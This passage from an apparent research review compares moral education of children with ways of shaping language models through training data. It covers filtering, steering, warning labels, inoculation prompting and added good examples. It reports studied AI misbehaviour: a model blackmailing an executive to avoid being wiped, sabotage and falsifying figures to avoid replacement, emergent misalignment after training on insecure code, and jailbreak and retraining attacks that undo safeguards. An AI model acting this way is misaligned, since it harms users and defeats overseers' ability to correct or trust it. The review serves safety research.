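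Other results are less encouraging. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* notes that some recent studies found that inoculation made people more likely to call any statement false. In its own experiment, an inoculation about accuracy helped people with false statements in favour of delaying climate action, but not with the three other kinds of statement. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation did little in a realistic feed. They point out that recognising a manipulative technique when a researcher asks about it is different from noticing it unprompted.

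These experiments also mostly measured belief rather than behavior. McGuire asked students whether they still believed in brushing their teeth after every meal, but didn't check whether they brushed. A boy who can refute every argument for shoplifting might still steal because his friends do.

### Scared Straight

American prisons tried to use bad examples to change conduct directly. In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences in New Jersey began shouting at visiting teenagers about prison life, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. *Scared Straight*, a 1979 television documentary about the programme, reported that 16 of 17 delinquents stayed out of trouble for three months afterwards. The documentary had no comparison group, but more than 30 other places soon copied the programme.

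*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine controlled trials of prison visits, involving 946 young people. In the New Jersey trial, 41% of those who visited the prison committed new offences within six months, compared with 11% of those who didn't. Across the seven trials with usable figures, a visit multiplied the odds of reoffending by about 1.7. If 30 out of 100 teenagers would have reoffended without a visit, about 42 would do so after one. Some agencies in the New Jersey trial had not assigned teenagers to groups properly, but the harm remained significant when the reviewers left that trial out.

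A later review makes the harm less certain. *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (Van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021) included more studies, later follow-ups and teenagers' own reports, and found almost no effect on delinquency, although the programmes improved attitudes towards crime by 0.46 standard deviations. A British *prison awareness technical report* considers both reviews and gives a best estimate of a 3% increase in offending. All the trials date from 1992 or earlier, and none of these assessments gives good reason to think that the visits prevent crime.

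A Californian trial showed an especially clear gap between attitudes and conduct. Teenagers who had visited the prison did better than the others on all eight measures of attitude, but 81% of them were arrested within a year, compared with 67% of the others. In an Illinois trial, the parents and teachers who answered a survey all supported the programme, although it had no detectable benefit.

Nobody knows why the visits might do harm, because the trials weren't designed to find out. Petrosino and colleagues first suspected the shouting, but one of the worst results came from a Michigan programme that only gave tours of a reformatory. Of the boys who went, 43% reoffended, compared with 17% of those who didn't go. Deviancy training is another possibility. The Michigan boys toured in groups of 15, and a boy who jokes about the cells on the way home may impress the others. Some teenagers may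 also have admired the inmates, whereas Spartan youths were unlikely to admire a drunken helot.

### When exposure helps

These studies suggest that it matters whether a bad example comes with an answer. McGuire's students read each objection along with a detailed refutation, and then had more to say when they encountered it again. Teenagers on a prison visit saw what crime can lead to, but seeing a frightening prison doesn't show a boy how to answer friends who suggest breaking into a car, or give him a reason to avoid crime if he doesn't expect to get caught.

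Who presents the example may matter too. In an inoculation message, the writer opposes the bad argument. In a prison visit, the inmates both give the warning and serve as the bad example, so a teenager who comes to respect them may not learn the lesson they intend. Plutarch kept these roles apart by having a teacher discuss Achilles' behaviour with the boys.

Peer approval is probably the most dangerous thing to add to a bad example, because it rewards a teenager for behaving badly himself. But the evidence comes partly from friendships, which were not randomly assigned, and the treatment studies suggest that a well-run group can avoid the problem. A simple experiment could test the effect of peers by having some teenagers visit a prison alone and others visit with their friends.

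It is harder to say how much exposure is too much. Brief exposure is not necessarily safe, since ten minutes was enough to teach nursery children how to attack a doll. Yet years of violent games seem to have little effect on most players. The boys who made the most trips to camp had the worst outcomes, but this may be because they were already in trouble.

None of these researchers tested the kind of shielding Plato wanted. They compared people who had seen one more bad example with people who hadn't, all of whom had grown up in the ordinary world. Even the nursery children who had watched no adult, calm or violent, used the mallet aggressively 13 times on average. McGuire's truisms come closest to a sheltered upbringing, because the students had hardly ever heard anyone question them, and those beliefs gave way easily. But a belief about check-ups is a poor proxy for character, and keeping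 children away from every bad example for years would be impractical and hard to justify.

No one has fully tested Plutarch's method here either. Researchers would need to introduce children to a wrongdoer they admire, have a teacher discuss his conduct with them over several months, and then see how the children behave when they think nobody is watching.

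## What happens when bad text is removed, explained or labelled in training data

Researchers can train several copies of a small model on different text, then measure what each copy knows, how it behaves, and how easily other people can change its behaviour afterwards.

Most leading developers already do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, and teaching the model its principles in post-training. How much such filters help depends greatly on what developers want to remove.

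### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering works best for removing technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model with too little information about dangerous biology to help anyone build a weapon, even after its developers had released it for download. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, and a few hundred steps of retraining usually undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

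The researchers listed suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier could check the rest, but the strictest version of the filter deleted them all without checking. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on harmless biology questions related to weapons.

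When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden topics, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of a dangerous topic. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models any of the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

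The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summaries. A model that can search the web could therefore look up much of what its developers had removed. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text.

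O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods, by adding papers that another model had rewritten to be wrong. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

All these results concern knowledge. A model trained without virology texts may still comply when a poisoner asks for help, just as a boy who has never seen a theft may be willing to steal. Plato wanted his judge to learn about injustice late, once his character had formed. A filtered model can also be given the missing information late, in a user's prompt, but filtering does nothing to form its character beforehand.

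The researchers similarly suspect that filtering works on precise facts because a model can learn them from only a small share of documents. A model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, almost anywhere because neither requires precise facts.

### What a filter misses

Every filter misses some bad text, and it can also remove good text. Suppose a developer has 500 billion tokens of text, of which 1%, or 5 billion, are bad. A filter that catches 95% of the bad text removes 4.75 billion tokens and leaves 250 million, roughly two thousand novels' worth. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the good text, the developer loses 9.9 billion good tokens, about twice the amount of bad text removed.

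A model can learn from the small amount of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that quoted a little of it. But their own experiments suggest that a filter aimed at knowledge can still work when some text gets through. They removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to preserve related biology. They deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the rest of a page that mentioned a disease once could stay.

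The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to cutting the computing power to about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. A poor classifier made filtering less effective, but removing more text could partly make up for this.

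Rathi and Radford also tested the worry that a learner cannot refuse what it does not recognise. They trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the models trained with medical text filtered out learned this better than the unfiltered ones. This suggests that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about.

Traits are harder to filter than topics. Medical terms are easy to find, but contempt can run through a whole conversation without appearing in any particular word. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) planted unwanted traits in post-training data and tested several ways to stop a model from learning them. For diffuse traits, deleting the offending tokens was less reliable than giving the model another explanation for the bad behaviour.

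### Adding 4chan on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model on more abusive language, which the paper calls toxicity, would make it easier to reduce the model's own abusive language later. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%.

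Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure this overlap for concept *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all other concepts *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another one. With *N* directions in *M* dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)). The team built a toy model with 12 features in 4 dimensions, where this minimum is about 0.43. A feature that rarely appeared in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of it.

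This matters for steering, a technique in which developers push a model's internal numbers away from an unwanted direction while it writes. If the direction for abuse lies close to the one for slang, pushing against abuse will also make the model worse at handling slang. Developers can push hard with less damage to the model's other abilities when the direction for abuse is mostly separate from the rest.

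The larger models behaved as this theory predicts. Simple classifiers using a model's internal numbers could tell abusive from harmless text more accurately in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on clean data. The next table shows how toxic the models' writing was on the Toxigen test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
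|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more abusive than the clean model without treatment but less abusive with it, though ordinary training on example answers made little difference. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

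The benefit depends on somebody steering the model, and a developer who publishes the 4chan base model without steering gives everyone a more abusive model than the clean one. Without steering, text designed to make the models comply with harmful requests succeeded 82% of the time against the 4chan model and 80% against the clean one. With strong steering, these figures fell to 38.5% and 46%.

Plutarch thought that musicians study discord to produce harmony. Li and colleagues found something similar in models trained partly on 4chan text, except that the developer does the judging. The model represents abuse clearly enough for the developer to find and suppress it. But Li and colleagues added the 4chan text to a fixed amount of clean text, so these models were trained on more text in total. They also tested offensive language, which may be a poor guide to subtler vices such as fraud.

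### Explaining instead of deleting

Maini and colleagues wanted to include explanations of what was wrong with harmful material in the pretraining text itself. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score, to miss as little harm as possible. They kept the safe documents and had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite those with scores from 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. They turned the worst documents into conversations in which someone asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. They then turned these refusals into articles with a moral lesson, which they call "moral education".

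One original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It describes the three Black victims and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rest is website clutter, including an invitation to join the conversation. In the rewrite, a child asks their mother about an old picture of people hanging from trees. She says it is a reminder of a time when some people "did very hurtful things to others" and explains racism in simple terms.

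The rewrite adds a judgement, but its opening lines leave out the town, the year and the fact that people bought such pictures as souvenirs. The souvenirs are arguably the most instructive detail, because they show how ordinary the cruelty had become. The original was like a museum caption on a terrible subject, and was not itself cruel. A pupil who read only the rewrite would know less about what happened in Duluth.

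The classifiers make mistakes too. When the team was choosing a model to score documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored an article about a student's robotic sunglasses 4 out of 5 for harm. The article included a joke that the sun is a massive glowing ball sending radiation at us, and the model treated this as a suggestion of self-harm. The team chose other software for scoring but used Llama 3.1 8B for rewriting.

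Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the text, then gave them all standard post-training, including practice at refusing harmful requests. All the models then refused nearly everything harmful, so the team trained them a little more on school maths problems. This extra training had nothing to do with safety, but it undid much of the earlier training. The table gives the attack success rate afterwards. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

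| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral-education texts added | 20.0% |
| Warning labels added, with filtered decoding | about 8% |

The model trained on only the safest text did worst. Maini and colleagues think it had not learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never been exposed to any. Milton and Kant would have expected something similar of a sheltered young person, though a five-point difference between small models is weak evidence.

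The drop after adding refusals is easier to explain, because in both the refusals and the test, somebody asks an assistant for something harmful and the assistant should say no. The further drop from 25.1% to 20.0% after adding the moral-education articles is more interesting, because the articles look much less like the test. But the researchers added them on top of everything else, so they may have helped because they gave reasons, or just because they were more text about the same harms. To tell which, researchers would have to add an equal amount of text that condemned the same acts without explaining why.

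O'Brien's team also tested some of these models and found that a filtered version was not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than an unfiltered one. The models also complied with harmful requests when a prompt contained several examples of an assistant doing so. Maini and colleagues are also inconsistent about the loss of usefulness, mentioning a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests in one place and finding no such loss in another.

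Other researchers have had mixed results with rewriting. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to clean up 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages while trying to keep any useful information. The rewritten messages scored lower for toxicity than conversations a chatbot wrote from scratch. This shows that the text became more polite, which is easier to achieve than making a model behave better.

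*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compared rewriting and deleting toxic or hateful sentences, which made up about 3% of the training data for very small models. Rewriting them reduced the models' social bias only slightly, while deleting them reduced it significantly but slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced bias less, so the benefit did not come simply from having less text. The researchers suspect that the rewriting model added its own biases. Rewriting may also have preserved stereotypes by making sentences polite without changing their meaning.

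### Warning labels

Labelling produced the largest improvement in Maini and colleagues' table. They inserted a special marker, meaning roughly "potentially unsafe content", at random points in harmful documents and never in safe ones. The marker came without an explanation, and the model learned to predict where it was likely to appear.

The researchers then used those predictions while the model was writing. Their method keeps several possible continuations of a sentence at once. At each step, it calculates how likely the warning marker is to come next after each continuation, discards the half where the marker is most probable, and keeps the most likely of the remaining continuations. With labels in pretraining and this method, the attack success rate after the maths training was about 8%. When the team introduced the labels only in post-training, it was about 30%.

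So a bare label can be useful if it comes early and something acts on it later. As with steering, part of the restraint comes from outside the model, like the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast. A person who removes the filtered writing method also removes that part of the restraint.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tried to teach models to notice when their own writing had become unsafe and stop. It added short reflections on safety throughout the pretraining text of models with 1.7 billion parameters. With post-training in a matching format, this substantially reduced attack success rates. It also stopped models from carrying out unsafe behaviour that they had generalised from safe text, which filtering and rewriting alone could not do. Even a perfect filter would not prevent such behaviour, because the text it came from contains nothing unsafe to remove.

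### When to start

Some members of Maini's team tested a version of Aristotle's advice that children should meet good things before bad ones. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten documents and refusals, with or without warning labels, at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Models given these later saw only safe text until then. One model saw only safe text throughout, which they count as starting at 100%.

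The best starting point depended on how the model wrote its answers. With ordinary writing, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that saw only safe text was the least safe. After further training on maths, starting at about 20% worked best. With the method that discards risky continuations, starting at the beginning usually worked best. The team suggests that a model needs a long time to learn a reliable link between the warning label and harmful content.

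An exception was that, with the filtered method, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted specially designed attack text better than the one that started at the beginning. With ordinary writing, timing made no noticeable difference to these attacks.

The results fit Aristotle's advice fairly well for ordinary writing. Training on wholesome text first and then adding guided exposure worked better than wholesome text alone or exposure from the start. The sheltered models also did worse on a test of general trivia. The model that saw only safe text answered 6.0% of questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that received the extra documents from the start, although their average scores across all the tests were much closer.

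But a model that starts earlier also sees more of the rewritten text and refusals. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that models that saw more of it were not consistently safer. This is not a full answer, because a moderate amount might be better than a little or a lot, as it was with 4chan posts. To test timing properly, the researchers would have to give every model the same amount of this material and change only when it appeared.

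### A few bad examples that spread

The bad text discussed so far was part of a very large mixture. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a much smaller amount can do damage when a model is trained on it late and by itself. They took a finished assistant and trained it to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then misbehaved in ways that had nothing to do with code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

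The developers had given examples of one bad habit, and the model seems to have learned what sort of character would have that habit. Rousseau's boy also drew a lesson from the story of Alexander that his tutor had not intended, but his lesson was limited to medicine.

Several teams have reproduced the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it after training on wrong answers in many fields, and in models that had never had safety training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to about 41% after training on risky financial advice. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues produced some emergent misalignment even with harmless examples, by training a model to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune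 recorder solos.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where the bad character comes from. They trained four open models on about 5,400 examples each of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice on the same subjects. Training on the harmful advice strengthened internal features connected with manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. Strengthening one such feature directly made a model give misaligned answers 62% of the time.

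The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated these features. They found many descriptions of villains, some on fan sites, and writing about domination and control. This supports the idea that a model learns bad characters in pretraining and that later training makes it act like one of them.

Yet training the models further on those web documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, and higher doses mostly made them incoherent. When the researchers instead trained them on questions and answers that another model had written from the same documents, up to about 10% of their answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with about 4% when the questions and answers came from random web pages. A description of a villain therefore seems less dangerous than an example of an assistant behaving like one. This is somewhat reassuring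 for a curator left with 250 million bad tokens, but Vetter and colleagues did not have the resources to test what happens when such documents are missing from pretraining.

### Good examples can hide the problem

One remedy is to add good examples, mixed in with the bad ones or afterwards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of harmless training data can reverse the damage, even if it is unrelated to safety. Dubiński and colleagues confirm that a model treated this way often passes the usual tests. They then changed the test questions to resemble the bad training data.

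In one experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was trained on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, nearly 9% of its answers were misaligned. The model had learned to act as an assistant that harms people when fish are involved.

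The pattern was stronger with insecure code. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations, it almost never gave a misaligned answer to the usual questions. When the researchers told it to answer in a format used in programming, the rate rose to about 22%. Models trained on only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers in this format, as did models trained on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones.

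Hartshorne and May found that a child who cheated in one test might be honest in another, so a school could easily misjudge a child from a single test. Developers have the same difficulty with these models, because they would have to guess which situations resemble the bad examples, and in real training data they may not know what the bad examples were.

### Telling the model to misbehave

Sometimes developers cannot remove the bad examples because the same examples teach something useful. Tan and colleagues found that it helps to change the instruction before them. They trained a model on maths solutions written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and wanted it to learn only the capitals. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." before each example. After training, the model was given new questions without this instruction, and it answered in English and often in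 capitals.

They call this inoculation prompting, and it also works on bad behaviour. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples of insecure code greatly reduced emergent misalignment, though the model still learned to write insecure code. Adding the same sentence to the examples of odd tastes in music also reduced emergent misalignment.

Their explanation is that training changes a model more when an example is hard to predict. If the instruction already calls for Spanish, a Spanish answer is easy to predict, so training on it does little to change how the model behaves in general. The content of the instruction matters, since one that mentioned code but not flaws had no such benefit. In a second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for answers that were both playful and brief. When they asked for brevity during training, the model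 ended up almost as playful as before but hardly any briefer when nobody asked it to be brief.

The name "inoculation prompting" is slightly misleading. McGuire's students read a weakened argument together with a refutation. In inoculation prompting, developers leave the bad examples at full strength, don't refute them, and instruct the model to behave badly. Anthropic's comparison with a child who plays a bully in a school play fits better.

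However, some prompts can still make an inoculated model misbehave after training. Tan and colleagues found that telling such a model "You write insecure code" could bring out broader misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions could do the same if they resembled the original instruction, as could instructions with the opposite meaning. The problem shrank, but did not disappear, when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its own models.

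One possible solution is to use an instruction that no user would write. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a token for this purpose. A new token means nothing to a model, so they first taught the model its meaning, using about 300 million tokens of documents in midtraining. In one document, a user has jaw pain and a heavy left arm after lifting weights, and an AI recommends rest, ibuprofen and ice. In a note, a researcher then explains that the symptoms could be signs of a heart attack, and that the AI would normally have sent the user for emergency care but was in a "quarantine" mode.

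The team then trained the model on thousands of examples of dangerous advice, each with an instruction saying that the model was in quarantine mode, and tested it without the instruction. A model with 120 billion parameters gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same instruction but never taught what it meant. The rates of broader misalignment were 17% and 41%. The documents about quarantine mode also helped when they described other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, so the model had learned more than a rule about medical and financial advice.

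Ordinary inoculation prompting still prevented dangerous advice better than the new token did, and worked about as well against broader misalignment. The new token did not reliably help in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Even in the model where it worked, instructions similar to those in training brought back some of the bad behaviour when the token was missing.

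## What happens when good examples and reasons are added to training data

Developers can also leave bad text in the training data unchanged and add good text. The added text can show an AI behaving well, with or without explaining why it should. Maini's team could not tell whether the reasons given in its "moral education" articles were what made them helpful. Several newer experiments come closer to an answer.

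### Stories about AI

Pretraining text contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it unflattering. Some is science fiction, and some is research that describes in detail how a model might deceive its developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI assistant will behave badly because AIs behave badly in the text it learned from. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions.

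They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most writing about AI, along with anything about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This came to about 9% of the pretraining text, and they repeated other documents to fill the gap. The third model got the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which AIs behaved badly, and the fourth got the same mix except that the AIs in the invented documents behaved well.

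Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million invented documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. In each one, an AI makes a high-stakes choice, and the text explains why the AI rejected the alternative.

The test questions also describe a choice and offer two answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals their developers specified, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from the people checking. The bad answer always offers the AI something attractive, such as more power or a way to avoid shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, the team had generated matching documents, on average about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 had none. The table shows how often each model chose the bad answer before post-training.

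| Training text | Questions with matching documents | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the writing about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. The bad examples made little difference, and none on the new questions. Similarly, in the honesty experiments with children, the story of George Washington's confession did more than the stories of punished liars. Both that story and the good examples in the training data showed the learner exactly the behavior being tested.

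Guessing would produce the bad answer 50% of the time. The model trained on ordinary text was close to that rate, so it may have had only a weak tendency either way, rather than a strong tendency toward bad answers that the good stories corrected.

Many of the good examples also show the AI considering the bad option before rejecting it, much as Odysseus longs to kill the maids and holds back. The training data for the model trained without writing about AI contained almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice. Tice and colleagues think this is partly why that model did worse. If so, their result would support guided exposure as well as good exemplars. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train another model on documents in which the AI behaves well without ever considering a bad option.

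### What lasted

All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. So ordinary post-training did not remove the difference made by pretraining, and it made the model trained on good examples slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or abusive material and had little to do with AIs seeking power.

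Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to train away, as in the experiment with 4chan posts. They did not test this explanation directly. Bad examples added in other ways, at later stages of training, left a model worse after post-training.

Before post-training, late documents had a larger effect on these models than early ones, whereas Plato thought the earliest stories leave the most lasting marks. After post-training, a model given good examples throughout training chose the bad answer 13.2% of the time, and a model given about a tenth as many, all at the end, did so 15.2% of the time. This fits poorly with the view of Aydin and colleagues, who wanted values in the text from the first token, but it helps developers, who can add the documents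 to a model they already have. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points as a result of the added documents.

The main weakness of the test is that the models only had to choose the better of two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well in a long task where nobody points out the choice. Tice and colleagues admit that their models were too small for a more realistic test. They also found that good examples did not protect a model from emergent misalignment.

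### A larger model and harder tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three to reason through maths and coding problems, leaving out safety training so that it wouldn't affect the comparison.

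On the two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In ordinary chats, the pattern mostly disappeared. Both copies trained on the documents did at least as well as the third, and the kind of document rarely mattered. The copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, but worse on a blackmail test. When the copies worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, all three did about equally well on average.

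OpenAI suggests that documents about AI behaviour, good or bad, may make a model more sensitive to the subject, so that later training improves its behaviour faster. If so, the topic of the examples matters more than whether the AI in them behaves well. OpenAI also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents may have needed to come earlier in training. Its experiment is still the best available check on Tice's result, and it did not reproduce that result in the settings that matter most.

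### Refusals with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from a failure in Anthropic's models. In a test with a fictional scenario, Claude handled a company's email and discovered that a man called Kyle was having an affair and that he was about to wipe Claude. Claude sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

The researchers think their earlier safety training had a gap because it consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the test required Claude to act on its own with tools. Without training on similar situations, the model treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI usually go. In a similar test, involving sabotage of cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped only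 the Claude persona.

The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on good examples. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios very like their tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did nothing wrong. Its average rate of misconduct on the tests fell surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%.

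Next, the researchers instructed the model to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules when generating the responses. They deleted this instruction before training. The AI in the responses still refused, but now it usually discussed the ethics as well. In one response, an AI could alter performance figures to stop a rival system from replacing it. It notes that this would be falsification, says that the comparison with its rival is unfair, and decides to object through the proper channels. Training on responses like this cut misconduct to about 3%.

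This may be weaker evidence for giving reasons than it looks, because the model was also instructed to be honest and to leave final decisions to humans. The new responses may therefore have differed in what the AI did as well as in how it explained itself. A cleaner experiment would keep the decisions identical and delete only the explanations.

The third method used training data that was very different from the test. A user describes a dilemma in which they could get something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude advises them. No AI is in danger, and there are no tools. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test that included ethical reasoning. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, much broader set of automated checks.

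Plutarch and Kant both had pupils judge other people's conduct, but it was never clear that this would improve the pupils' own. It apparently did improve Claude's, though merely giving advice achieved little. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no training at all. The model therefore had to learn from good advice, which required someone to know what good advice was.

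The separate checks matter because a model can pass a test just because it was trained on it. Anthropic had used near-copies of the blackmail test to train an earlier release, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Similarly, if a school rehearsed Hartshorne and May's coin test until every pupil returned the coin, it would have trouble telling from the test which pupils were honest.

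Another result suggests that some of these gains come from a mechanism that has nothing to do with understanding ethics. Kutasov and colleagues also told the model during training that it would stop at nothing to achieve its goals, but trained it on well-behaved responses. They report that this reduced misconduct by more. Tan and colleagues' explanation of inoculation prompting would account for this, since good conduct from a supposedly ruthless AI is very hard to predict.

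### Constitutions and fiction

Anthropic's researchers also trained models on documents that looked like ordinary pretraining text. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. The stories often narrated the AI's thoughts as it dealt with criticism or kept calm in a difficult conversation. None of the stories targeted the blackmail test, but training on both kinds of document reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

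The stories come close to what Aydin and colleagues imagined, with values and inner life written into the text. It isn't clear which part of the stories helps. Kutasov and colleagues think portraying a psychologically healthy character does, but they say any collection of stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well.

Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they had not just memorised it. But their knowledge matched their character only loosely. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a child may know exactly what a good Christian would say but give a different answer when asked for her own opinion.

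The benefits lasted through further training with rewards, but Kutasov and colleagues don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they can't fully explain why models learn the constitution better from documents than from conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the tests of misconduct, but they point out that this result covers only the situations in the tests.

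### The same examples, two different lessons

The boy Rousseau describes admired Alexander for swallowing nasty medicine, because the story didn't include an explanation of what he was supposed to admire. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed the same problem in a model and found a way to control it.

Researchers trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences by a belief in affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them by a love of America. Both copies then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese, which is both cheap and American, to Brie. Because they had read different explanations, the copies learned different things from the same conversations. The first favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and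 the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

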